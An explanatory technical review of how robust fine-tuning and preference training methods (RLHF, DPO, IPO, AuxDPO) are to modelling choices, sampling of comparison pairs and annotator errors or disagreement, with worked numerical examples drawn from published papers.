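# How robust are fine-tuning and preference training to modelling choices, data collection and feedback errors?

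## What is a post-training update, and what would make it robust?

Developers build a large language model in two phases. In pre-training, they adjust its parameters until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or part of one) in a vast body of text. Meta pre-trained Llama 3, its 2024 family of models, on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026). In post-training, developers change the resulting model's behaviour with far less data: example answers from experts, judgements about which of two answers is better, or scores from an automatic checker.

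In this second phase, annotators disagree and make mistakes, someone has to choose which answers they see, and the equation that turns their choices into a training signal is chosen largely for mathematical convenience. Loosely speaking, a post-training update is robust if small differences in the feedback, the selection of answers or the equation would have left the finished model nearly the same, or nearly as good. This definition covers several distinct properties, and a method can have one without another.

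A policy π is the model treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, where π(y) is the probability of response y. The reference policy, π_ref, is the policy before the update. Most of the theory handles one prompt at a time, so the formulas here omit the prompt.

### From demonstrations to comparisons

The simplest update is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Experts write responses to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability of those responses by minimising the average of −log π(y). As Zeng and colleagues note, this has the same solution as minimising KL(π_E ‖ π), where π_E is the experts' own distribution over responses. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

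KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)],

which is zero when two distributions agree and positive otherwise. SFT is therefore imitation.

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) places instruction tuning of this kind before training on preferences. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes the usual way to collect preferences, which is to draw several candidate responses from the fine-tuned model and have people compare them in pairs. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. He also cautions that the "chosen" response in a pair is only better than the other one, and both may be wrong.

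Learning from such pairs requires some theory of how people choose. Nearly everyone starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a single number, its reward r, and makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference:

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

One way to derive the formula is to assume that a person perceives each response's reward plus random noise and picks whichever response looks better at that moment. If the noise for each response independently follows the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the result is exactly this sigmoid. A response with reward 1 beats one with reward 0 about 73 per cent of the time, and a difference of 2 raises that to about 88 per cent.

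### RLHF, DPO and IPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the model in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that outputs a score for a response, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where y_w is the response that won the comparison and y_l the one that lost. They then look for the policy that maximises

E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

with y drawn from π. The second term is the KL penalty. It keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. A larger β means a smaller move.

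This problem has an exact solution:

π_r(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives the short proof. Rearranging the objective turns it into β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its best value, zero, only when π equals π_r.

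If three responses A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0, the reference policy is uniform and β = 1, then the weights are e² ≈ 7.39, e ≈ 2.72 and 1. They add up to 11.11, so the trained policy has probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the average reward rises from 1 to 1.575. With β = 2, the probabilities are about 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186, which is closer to the reference policy.

For a real model nobody can compute Z, because the sum runs over every possible text. RLHF gets round this by sampling responses and improving the policy step by step. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut, which is to run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms gives

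r(y) = β log [π_r(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z.

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and log Z is the same for both responses, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for human choices that contains policies and no reward. Put the policy under training in place of π_r, ask for the parameters that make the recorded choices most likely, and the result is the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO):

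L(π) = −average of log σ( β log [π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log [π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] ).

The quantity β log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] now serves as the reward, so it is called the implicit reward. In the example, log(0.665/0.245) = 1, which is the true difference between A and B.

The formula for π_r gives the best policy among all probability distributions, but a network with finitely many parameters can express only some of them, called its policy class. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO recovers the RLHF policy if some policy in the class has the true reward as its implicit reward. If none does, the policy DPO learns generally depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

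Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, does without the Bradley–Terry model. Part of the motive, as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains, was that an explicit reward model had been restraining the policy, and DPO removes it. IPO maximises the probability of winning a comparison directly:

E[P(y beats y′)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

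with y drawn from π and y′ from the sampling distribution μ, the distribution that supplies the compared responses. The solution has the same shape as before, except that each response's average chance of beating a draw from μ replaces its reward. In practice one minimises the average of

( log [π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − log [π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] − 1/(2β) )²,

so that each comparison pulls the gap between winner and loser towards a fixed size, where DPO keeps widening it.

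With the three responses and a uniform μ, the average win probabilities are 0.704, 0.500 and 0.296 (counting a draw against an identical response as one half). At β = 1, IPO gives 0.403, 0.329 and 0.268, which is much flatter than the RLHF answer from the same preferences. Much of the difference is one of scale, because probabilities span a narrower range than rewards. Reducing IPO's β to about 0.204 gives the same answer as RLHF (0.665, 0.245 and 0.090), but only because the rewards in this example are evenly spaced.

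### The update as a function

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) treats IPO as an explicit map from a table of preference probabilities, a sampling distribution and a reference policy to a trained policy. (The paper's β is the inverse of the one here.) The other preference methods can be described the same way, with the inputs grouped into modelling choices, the sampling distribution and the labels.

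Modelling choices include the preference model, the objective, the policy class, the reference policy and β. The sampling distribution μ is also partly a choice. Lambert reports that practitioners think it important to collect comparisons on responses from the model they are training, or a closely related model, but concedes that the need for this is not well documented. If the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, the ideal solution for some objectives does not depend on μ, though Chen and colleagues call this invariance "fragile".

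Some labelling errors are slips, which theorists usually model as random flips, and others are systematic, such as favouring long or flattering answers. Collection also discards information. Lambert describes annotators who marked their preference on an eight-point scale, and the developers then reduced each mark to a win or loss. When an automatic checker supplies the score, its errors replace the annotator's.

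Much of the analysis concerns the population solution, the policy that a method would return with unlimited data. Studying it first separates faults in the method from chance errors due to a small sample. This analysis assumes that training finds the exact minimum, so it also leaves out the effects of the random seed and the optimiser's settings.

### Four senses of robustness

The strictest sense of robustness is invariance. An update is invariant to a change in its inputs if the population solution is exactly the same before and after, whether or not that solution is good. For example, adding 5 to every reward in the example gives rewards of 7, 6 and 5, which produce the same choices and the same trained policy. Rafailov and colleagues state the general result for any shift that is constant across the responses to a prompt.

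An update is consistent if the trained policy converges to a chosen target, such as the RLHF policy for the true reward, as the number of comparisons grows without limit. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that if people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted preference probabilities converge to the true ones. Consistency is a property of the limit only, so a consistent method can still do badly at every sample size a developer can afford.

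Under a guarantee of bounded degradation, an error of size ε lowers performance by at most C × ε, for some fixed constant C and a stated range of ε. Suppose a reward model is off by at most δ on every response. Then its estimate of any policy's KL-penalised objective is also off by at most δ, and the policy that maximises this estimate falls short of the true optimum by at most 2δ. If the reward model scores A, B and C at 1.5, 1.5 and 0, then δ is 0.5 and the bound is 1. The trained policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0.450, 0.450 and 0.100, and its actual shortfall is only 0.109. The bound requires the error to be small on every response. A reward model that is accurate on average over its training data may still be far off elsewhere, and then this argument gives no useful bound.

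Stability compares two training runs without measuring how close either is to the truth. An update is stable if a small change in the inputs, such as one label out of a thousand, causes a correspondingly small change in the trained parameters or the policy.

An update can be correct on average but unstable, even with only two responses. Suppose people prefer A to B 80 per cent of the time, and take β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, so that the RLHF target gives A a probability of 0.8. A developer collects three labels. DPO then gives A a probability equal to the share of labels in its favour: 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Averaged over repeated samples, this probability is exactly 0.8. But changing a single label moves it by a third, and in 51 per cent of samples all three labels favour A, so B's probability drops to zero. A heavier penalty does not prevent this. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point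 out that when a true preference of 0.8 appears as 1 in a small sample, DPO gives the losing response zero probability whatever the value of β.

On the same three labels, IPO gives A a probability between 0.378 and 0.622, and changing one label moves that probability by at most 0.083. With unlimited data, it converges to 0.574. The result is stable but misses the target of 0.8, although IPO is designed for a different target and is consistent for that one. In the limiting case, an update ignores the labels and returns the reference policy, which makes it as stable as possible. A very large β comes close to this.

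Robustness also depends on which input varies. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained small policies to choose among three responses, using three comparisons that formed a clean ranking. They trained for 18,000 steps with ten random seeds per setting. DPO put all its probability on the top response at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when the penalty was strong. Results barely varied between seeds for either method, so DPO was very stable across seeds in a setting where a few labels determined the outcome. These were toy policies, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF avoids the worst of the problem because its reward model never fits the extreme labels completely.

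### What to measure

Theorists mostly use the suboptimality gap, the true average reward of a comparison policy minus that of the trained one. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) uses it to analyse reward models fitted by maximum likelihood. Calculating the gap requires the true reward, which is available in a theorem or a simulation but hardly ever for real users. The KL divergence between two trained policies measures how much they differ without requiring a reward, so it suits questions of stability. Most experiments report win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's response to the other's.

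Here is how these measures rate three policies against the RLHF target in the three-response example.

| Policy | Probabilities of A, B, C | Suboptimality gap | KL(policy ‖ target) | Target's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards misjudged as 1.5, 1.5, 0 | 0.450, 0.450, 0.100 | 0.226 | 0.109 | 55.0% |
| IPO at β = 1 | 0.403, 0.329, 0.268 | 0.440 | 0.188 | 59.0% |
| Untrained reference | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.575 | 0.309 | 61.7% |

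The KL column is also the shortfall in the penalised objective, since the two are equal when β = 1. Win rate compresses the differences between policies, because even the policy with no training wins 38 per cent of its contests against the target.

Proofs about stability usually measure the distance between parameters. This can mislead in the other direction, because identical policies can have parameters that are far apart. For example, if a policy's parameters are scores that it turns into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising, the scores 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 102, 101 and 100, yet the two sets are about 173 units apart. Proofs that use this measure have to rule out such duplicates first.

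Win rates also depend on the judge. Zeng and colleagues cite a comparison on a public set of conversations in which GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model in 42% of cases and the DPO model in 30%, with 28% ties. Converting GPT-4's preferences into a difference in reward would require a preference model such as Bradley–Terry.

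## What if people do not choose the way the preference model assumes?

The Bradley–Terry model claims more than that people usually pick the better response. Take the odds of a choice, p/(1 − p), and then their logarithm, the log-odds. Under the model, the log-odds that i beats j equal r(i) − r(j), so they add along a chain of comparisons:

log-odds(i beats k) = log-odds(i beats j) + log-odds(j beats k).

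Under the preference model, if people prefer A to B 80 per cent of the time (odds of 4 to 1) and B to C 80 per cent of the time, they must prefer A to C about 94 per cent of the time (odds of 16 to 1). Ten responses to a prompt form 45 pairs, and nine reward differences determine the probabilities for all 45. The model also rules out cycles, in which people usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

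*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) treats the random noise in the model's derivation as each annotator's personal bias. For the Bradley-Terry model to hold, the difference between an annotator's biases towards two responses must follow the standard logistic distribution for every prompt and every pair. If the difference is normally distributed instead, the result is Thurstone's model, which has a similar S-shaped curve.

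The link function is the curve that turns a difference in reward into a choice probability. A developer may assume the wrong link function, or may wrongly assume that people's choices reflect a single reward.

### Strong preferences

Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, asked how much the prediction for one pair changes when the probability for another pair changes slightly. If i beats j with probability 0.99 and j beats k with probability 0.01, the odds are 99 and 1/99. The model multiplies these to get odds of 1 for i against k, which is a probability of 0.50. If the first probability rises to 0.999, an increase of less than one percentage point, the odds for i against k become 999/99, or about 10.1, and the predicted probability rises by 41 points to about 0.91.

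The rate of change comes from differentiating the chain equation. The derivative of log[p/(1 − p)] is 1/[p(1 − p)], so if the second comparison stays fixed,

∂p(i,k)/∂p(i,j) = p(i,k)[1 − p(i,k)] / ( p(i,j)[1 − p(i,j)] ).

At the starting point, this rate is 0.25/0.0099, or about 25. The rate is large only if p(i,j) is close to 0 or 1 and p(i,k) is not, which requires two strong preferences in opposite directions. If both comparisons had a probability of 0.99, the predicted p(i,k) would be 0.9999 and the rate only about 0.01.

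Two reward models can therefore fit the recorded comparisons almost equally well and disagree about a pair that nobody compared. In Xu and Kankanhalli's example, the data contain probabilities of 0.99 and 0.02, and two trained models learn 0.9999 and 0.9801 for the first. Their predictions for the unseen pair are then about 0.995 and 0.50. (The paper prints 0.96 for the former, but its own formula gives 0.995.)

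It is less clear how often this matters. Under Xu and Kankanhalli's formula, the rate exceeds 2 for 7.4 per cent of all possible probability pairs and exceeds 10 for 0.3 per cent. The formula weights all pairs equally, but a dataset with many near-unanimous verdicts would have a larger share of pairs with high rates.

Using another link would not remove the problem. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the rate can exceed any value under every link that is strictly increasing, symmetric and continuously differentiable and that runs from 0 to 1. But the size of the jump depends on the link. With Thurstone's normal curve, the change from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the prediction from 0.50 to 0.78, whereas the logistic curve raises it to 0.91. A developer would need a great many comparisons of nearly one-sided pairs to tell the two curves apart at that extreme.

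Xu and Kankanhalli also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In every dataset, the first animal beat the second in 99 per cent of samples, and no sample compared the first with the third. The share of samples in which the second beat the third varied across datasets from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. When that share is only 0.05, Bradley–Terry already predicts that the first beats the third with probability 0.84. The trained models' preferences swung from near 0 to near 1 after small changes in the data. But some swings fell outside the regions that the theory marks as sensitive, which they suspect was due to the model's existing biases and difficulties in optimisation. The experiment is better evidence that such jumps happen than that the chain equation explains them.

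As a remedy, they suggest collecting rankings of three or more responses, because the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, has smaller sensitive regions. But those regions concern the probabilities of whole rankings. For any two responses, Plackett–Luce still predicts the choice with the Bradley–Terry formula, so the jump from 0.50 to 0.91 remains.

### How wrong can the reward be if the model of people is slightly wrong?

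Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how a wrong model of human choice affects inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward with parameters θ from a person's actions in a task. The person takes action a in situation s with probability π*(a | s; θ). The learner assumes different probabilities, π̃(a | s; θ), and chooses the θ that makes the recorded actions most likely. Hong and colleagues assume throughout that the data single out one correct value of θ, called θ*.

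Their first theorem is negative. Take any task with continuous actions, any assumed model, any dataset and any ε > 0. Then there is a true policy π* with these properties:

- KL(π* ‖ π̃) is below ε in every situation and for every possible reward.
- Each recorded action is the one the person was most likely to take.
- The squared error in θ is more than half the largest squared distance between any two parameter values.

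The proof adds a narrow spike to the person's behaviour. In the paper's example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, θ determines whether low or high numbers earn more, and the data consist of one action. The person behaves as assumed, except that when θ is below 0.001 they overweight a tiny band around the observed action by a factor of a billion. If the band is narrow enough, it hardly affects the KL divergence, but it still determines which θ best explains the data.

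Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, and their second theorem excludes the case. It requires both π* and π̃ to be strongly log-concave in θ, which means that for some c > 0 and for every s, a, θ and θ′,

log π(a | s; θ′) ≤ log π(a | s; θ) + ∇log π(a | s; θ) · (θ′ − θ) − (c/2)‖θ′ − θ‖².

If the log-probability of each action curves downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least c, as the reward parameters θ vary, then the expected squared error in θ is at most 2/c times the average of KL(π* ‖ π̃). This average is taken at the true reward, over the situations the person actually visits. Halving the divergence therefore halves the bound.

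This carries over only partly to pairwise comparisons. A comparison has only two outcomes, which leaves no room for a spike. With a single unknown reward difference, the curvature of the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood is p(1 − p), the same quantity that governed the jumps above, so 2/c is about 8 if p stays near 0.5 and about 202 if p can reach 0.99. With more than one unknown, the condition fails because one comparison constrains the reward in only one direction. The theorem as stated therefore does not cover a neural reward model trained on pairs.

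The experiments are encouraging, though they involve small control tasks with one unknown parameter. Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, misjudged the physics or were still learning, and they also fitted a policy to ten real players of a lunar landing game. The error in the inferred reward shrank as the assumed model approached the actual behaviour. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied a larger mismatch between the two. In their simulations, treating every person as Boltzmann-rational (choosing options with probability proportional to the exponential of their value) did far more harm to the inferred reward than the irrationality itself. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small nearby reward because they cannot see a larger one further away, and inference under the Boltzmann model then underestimates how much they want the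 larger one. The two results are compatible because a short-sighted person can behave very differently from what the Boltzmann model predicts.

Some errors in the preference model do no harm. Skalse and Abate (2022) study which errors inverse reinforcement learning tolerates in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and their *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) covers how much damage errors do. For a single prompt, the conditions for an error to be harmless follow from the formula for the RLHF policy. The ranking of responses stays the same if the inferred reward is a strictly increasing function of the true one. The policy stays the same at a given β if the two rewards differ by a constant. If the developer can also retune β, the rewards can differ by a positive factor as well. For instance, if annotators are twice as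 noisy as assumed, the inferred rewards are half as large, and halving β restores the intended policy.

### Annotators who want different things

So far we have assumed one true reward, which people perceive imperfectly. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) drop that assumption in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They define hidden context as anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they followed. Each person has a utility u(a, z) for response a, where z is the hidden context. The data show only how often a is chosen over another response b, pooled across all values of z.

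They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to such data ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability that a response beats one drawn uniformly from the whole set (a draw against itself counts as one half). The proof assumes unlimited data, uniformly random pairs, a reward function free to take any values and a small penalty on large rewards, which guarantees a unique solution. If we ignore the penalty, minimizing the loss makes each response's average predicted win rate equal its average observed win rate. The predicted average rises with the response's reward, so ranking responses by reward gives the same order as ranking them by observed average. With other sampling distributions, the order can depend on which pairs people compared.

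Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for university applicants whose users are mostly well off, so that it learns to say little about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. To put numbers on a case like theirs, let 80 per cent of annotators be well off and 20 per cent poor, with these utilities for three responses:

| Response | Well-off group | Poor group | Average utility | Borda count | Fitted reward |
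|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay advice | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.767 | 2.60 |
| Interview advice | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.433 | 0.70 |
| Grant information | 0.5 | 10 | 2.4 | 0.300 | 0 |

Grant information has the highest average utility but the lowest Borda count. Starting from a uniform reference policy with β = 1, RLHF gives the three responses probabilities of 0.816, 0.123 and 0.061. Average utility falls from 1.40 before training to 1.06 after it, whereas training on the average utilities would have raised it to 1.94. IPO drops the Bradley–Terry assumption but does not help, because with a uniform μ it replaces the reward with the Borda count.

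The labels do not contain the information needed to recover average utility, so better fitting would not fix this. If the poor group's utility of 10 were 1.1 instead, every annotator would still make the same choices, but the average utility of grant information would drop to 0.62, the lowest of the three. Estimating averages requires data other than choices, such as ratings on a common scale, and a justification for comparing one person's ratings with another's.

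Borda count can also give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. Suppose 55 per cent of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and 45 per cent rank them B, A, C. A has the highest Borda count. If the minority pretends to rank A last, B overtakes it.

Optimisation then amplifies whatever majority the labels contain. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show that with two responses, the RLHF or DPO policy gives each a probability proportional to π_ref(y) p^(1/β), where p is the share of raters who prefer it. For an 80 per cent majority, an even reference policy and β = 0.1, the odds are 4¹⁰, about a million to one. They propose separating the KL penalty's two effects, keeping the policy near the reference and keeping it diverse, so that a developer can match the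 80–20 split. Whether a developer should match it depends on whether the minority made mistakes or had different preferences, and a single anonymous split is not enough to tell. Slocum and colleagues cite a disagreement rate of 37 per cent between raters in HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness, and note that much of it is probably noise. Where it is noise, favouring the majority corrects mistakes.

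As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues have the reward model output a distribution of scores for each response. On combined helpfulness and harmlessness data, the spread of scores showed where the two sets of labelling instructions conflicted. Penalising responses with a wide spread made the reward model much less likely to prefer responses that comply with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). The developer still has to decide how much weight to give disagreement.

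### Keeping only the order, or estimating the link

Sun and colleagues reply that much of the worry about Bradley–Terry is misplaced, because a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. Bradley–Terry has this property, which they call order consistency, and so does a simpler method that uses an ordinary binary classifier. They compared the two methods in more than 12,000 training runs on six language models. The Borda theorem partly supports their argument. If there is one true reward and the real link is any strictly increasing curve, a response with a higher reward also has a higher average win rate. Under the theorem's conditions, a Bradley–Terry fit with the wrong link still ranks the responses correctly.

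Order consistency is enough for a developer who samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest score, but the KL-penalised policy also depends on the gaps between rewards, which order consistency does not preserve. In the earlier example, the true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. If the reward model instead returns 2, 1.9 and 0, the order is still correct, but the trained policy has probabilities of 0.490, 0.444 and 0.066. Its average true reward is 1.424, compared with 1.575 under the correct rewards.

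In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) tries to recover the spacing between rewards without assuming a particular link function. He keeps a single reward r and models the probability that y beats y′ as Φ(r(y) − r(y′)), where Φ is an unknown increasing function shared by all prompts and pairs. Bradley–Terry assumes that log-odds add along a chain, so the log-odds of a beating c equal the log-odds of a beating b plus those of b beating c. Kallus assumes only that some transformation of the probabilities adds in this way, and uses the data to determine which one.

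As in DPO, the implicit reward β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] replaces the reward. Since Φ is unknown, it can absorb β, so in the resulting model the choice depends on the policy only through the difference between two log-ratios. The developer therefore cannot learn the scale of the reward from the data, and has to limit how far the policy may move, as measured by KL divergence, instead of choosing β in advance.

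Kallus offers three ways to fit the policy. The first alternates between improving the policy and fitting the best increasing curve to the labels. The second estimates the curve by smoothing the labels, in a way that gives errors in the curve only a second-order effect on the policy. The third needs no curve and instead ranks comparisons against each other, so that clear wins score above narrow ones. All three converge to the optimal policy under his conditions, mainly that the policy class contains that policy and that the comparisons are varied enough to distinguish different spacings. He does not prove a convergence rate for the first. For one rich class of policies, the error of the second shrinks roughly as n^(−1/4) and that of the third as n^(−1/12), where n is the number of comparisons. Halving the error therefore takes about 16 times as much data with the second method and about 4,000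 times with the third.

In simulations with ten possible responses and 1,000 comparisons, all the methods did well when the link was logistic. As Kallus made the link less logistic, DPO got worse and the smoothing method stayed ahead throughout. He repeated the test on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, using another model's scores as the true reward. DPO again got worse, but results for the first two methods were noisy, and with four runs per setting he advises reading the results only qualitatively. The steadiest alternative was a version of the ranking method that uses a logistic loss to make training practical, which his convergence theorem does not cover.

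Assuming a shared link is a real restriction. Suppose we know only that the better response wins more than half the time, by a margin that can vary arbitrarily from pair to pair. Kallus points out that we can then learn little from the data beyond which response in each pair has the higher reward, which is not enough to determine the optimal policy when the policy class is flexible.

Allowing the link to be unknown does not fix the college example either. There, essay advice always beats interview advice, and each of them beats grant information 80 per cent of the time. With one reward and an increasing link, a higher win rate means a larger gap in reward, so essay advice must be further above interview advice than above grant information. Interview advice must then have a lower reward than grant information, but it beats grant information 80 per cent of the time.

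## What if the model cannot represent the reward behind the preferences?

DPO can make a model worse even if people choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, every label is honest and the developer has unlimited data. This is because its implicit reward has to come from a policy that the network can express. With m possible responses to a prompt, a reward is a list of m numbers. A policy with d adjustable parameters can produce only a d-dimensional set of such lists, and a language model has vastly more possible texts than parameters. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that the true reward typically lies outside this set. The difference in dimensions does not determine how far outside it lies, and a large network might come close on all the responses that matter.

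### A projection weighted by the data

When the true reward is out of reach, DPO returns the nearest implicit reward available, and the comparison data determine what counts as near. Let n(y, y′) be the share of comparisons between y and y′, P the true preference probability and P̂ = σ(r̂(y) − r̂(y′)) the probability under an implicit reward r̂. With unlimited data, DPO picks the r̂ that minimises

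Σ n(y, y′) KL( P(y beats y′) ‖ P̂(y beats y′) ),

where each KL divergence compares two distributions over who wins. The proof takes one step. For each pair, the average DPO loss equals this divergence plus the entropy of the label (its inherent unpredictability), and the entropy does not depend on the policy.

When no available policy fits every pair, improving the fit on one pair worsens it on another, and training favours the pair that annotators compared more often. The result also depends on the choice of pairs when preferences violate the Bradley–Terry model, but that is a separate problem.

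### Three responses and one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues illustrate the problem using three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Training starts from θ = 0, where each response has probability 1/3 and the expected reward is 1.

Up to a constant, the implicit rewards of responses 1, 2 and 3 are βθ, −βθ and 0. The policy can therefore raise response 1 above response 3 only by pushing response 2 below response 3. If nearly all the comparisons are between 1 and 3, DPO matches their true reward difference of 1 by setting βθ = 1, so θ = 1/β. If nearly all are between 1 and 2, DPO matches their true difference of −1 by setting 2βθ = −1, which makes θ negative.

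Here are the results at β = 10. The last column subtracts the KL penalty from the expected reward.

| Training | θ | Probabilities of 1, 2, 3 | Expected reward | Penalised objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs 1–3 | 0.100 | 0.367, 0.301, 0.332 | 0.968 | 0.935 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs 1–2 | −0.050 | 0.317, 0.350, 0.333 | 1.017 | 1.009 |
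| DPO, nearly all pairs 2–3 | −0.200 | 0.269, 0.402, 0.329 | 1.073 | 0.941 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | −0.043 | 0.319, 0.348, 0.333 | 1.014 | 1.008 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.053 | 0.316, 0.351, 0.333 | 1.018 | 1.009 |

When pair 1–3 dominates, the best response loses probability and the expected reward falls below that of the untrained policy. When pair 2–3 dominates, the policy moves in the right direction but too far, and the KL penalty outweighs the gain in reward. In every row, the labels are clean, the data are unlimited and all three pairs appear, though sometimes rarely. The reference policy gives every response a reasonable probability, so a lack of coverage does not explain these failures.

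DPO can move the wrong way without an extreme imbalance. If pairs 1–2 and 2–3 are equally common, this happens once pair 1–3 is about 3.65 times as common as either, or about 65 per cent of the data. A smaller β does not help, since the loss depends on β and θ only through their product. With nearly all pairs 1–3, the expected reward is 0.845 at β = 1. It returns to almost 1 at β = 0.1, but only because response 1 has nearly all the probability and response 2 has almost none.

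IPO fails in the same way. Gopalan and colleagues ran the example with 50 comparisons of responses 1 and 3 and five of each other pair, and both DPO and IPO ranked the best response last. With ten comparisons of each pair, both methods raised the expected reward. If responses were drawn independently from this uniform reference policy, the three pairs would be equally common, so the reversal happens only if someone selects or filters the pairs unevenly.

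### Why two-stage RLHF takes a different step

RLHF with an accurate reward model cannot lower the expected reward below that of the reference policy, whatever the policy class. The reference policy belongs to the class and has a KL penalty of zero, so the policy that maximises expected reward minus the penalty must score at least as high on that objective as the reference policy. Since the penalty is never negative, the maximising policy's expected reward must also be at least as high.

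For small moves, Gopalan and colleagues derive a formula for the RLHF solution. They replace the expected reward with its linear approximation around the starting parameters and the KL penalty with its quadratic one, which gives

θ* = θ₀ + (1/β) F⁻¹ g.

Here g is the gradient of the expected reward and F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each change in the parameters alters the policy's probabilities. If F has no inverse, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse. This is a natural-gradient step, meaning a gradient step with distance measured by how much the policy changes instead of how much the parameters change. In the example, g = (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3 and F = 2/3, so θ* = −0.5/β. At β = 10 this gives −0.05, while the exact optimum is −0.053.

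Both g and F are averages over the reference policy's own responses. Neither depends on how often each pair of responses is compared, so these frequencies can affect RLHF only through errors in the reward model.

The formula also implies that DPO should do well when the developer draws both responses independently from the reference policy and the reward differences are small. DPO's weighted divergence is then approximately a weighted squared error, and minimising that error gives the same θ* as the natural-gradient step. In the table, DPO with balanced pairs reaches −0.043 instead of −0.05 because reward differences of 1 and 2 are large enough for the sigmoid's curvature to affect the result.

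The general results depend on a large β. In their conference slides, Gopalan and colleagues explain that a large β stretches the set of implicit rewards and flattens it near the starting point, so a linear approximation fits. They prove that raising β can make the approximation error as small as desired, provided the log-probabilities vary smoothly with the parameters. The proof does not establish how large β must be for a real network. The three-response reversal does not need this approximation, because its implicit rewards are exactly linear in θ.

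### What AuxDPO adds

Gopalan and colleagues use the formula to repair DPO. Many different rewards lead to the same RLHF step, because a policy with few parameters cannot respond to every difference between them. Their method, AuxDPO, adds an auxiliary variable δ(y) to the implicit reward of each response and trains these offsets together with the policy. It restricts them to combinations that would leave the RLHF step unchanged:

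Σ π_ref(y) δ(y) ∇log π_ref(y) = 0.

The offsets can then explain the part of the preferences that the policy cannot represent, without pulling the policy towards it.

In the example, the constraint forces responses 1 and 2 to have the same offset, s, and response 3's offset can be set to zero. To fit the true rewards, AuxDPO needs βθ + s = 1 and −βθ + s = 2. The solution is s = 1.5 and βθ = −0.5, which is the natural-gradient step. All three preference probabilities now fit exactly, so how often annotators compared each pair no longer matters, as long as the compared pairs link all the responses. With pair 1–3 alone, only the first equation remains, and it has infinitely many solutions.

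AuxDPO relies on the large-β approximation. In the simulation with 50 comparisons of pair 1–3, whose DPO results correspond to β = 1, AuxDPO reached θ = −0.50 and an expected reward of 1.20. This is far better than DPO's 0.895 but below the 1.42 of the exact RLHF optimum at β = 1, where θ ≈ −1.00.

The version for language models also departs from the theorem by giving offsets only to the responses in the dataset, not to every possible response. If the network has far more parameters than the dataset has responses, the gradients in the constraint will usually be linearly independent, so the only exact solution is to set every offset to zero. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues instead tested a looser method than the one they analysed. It penalises violations of the constraint within each batch and adds a term that keeps the offsets away from zero.

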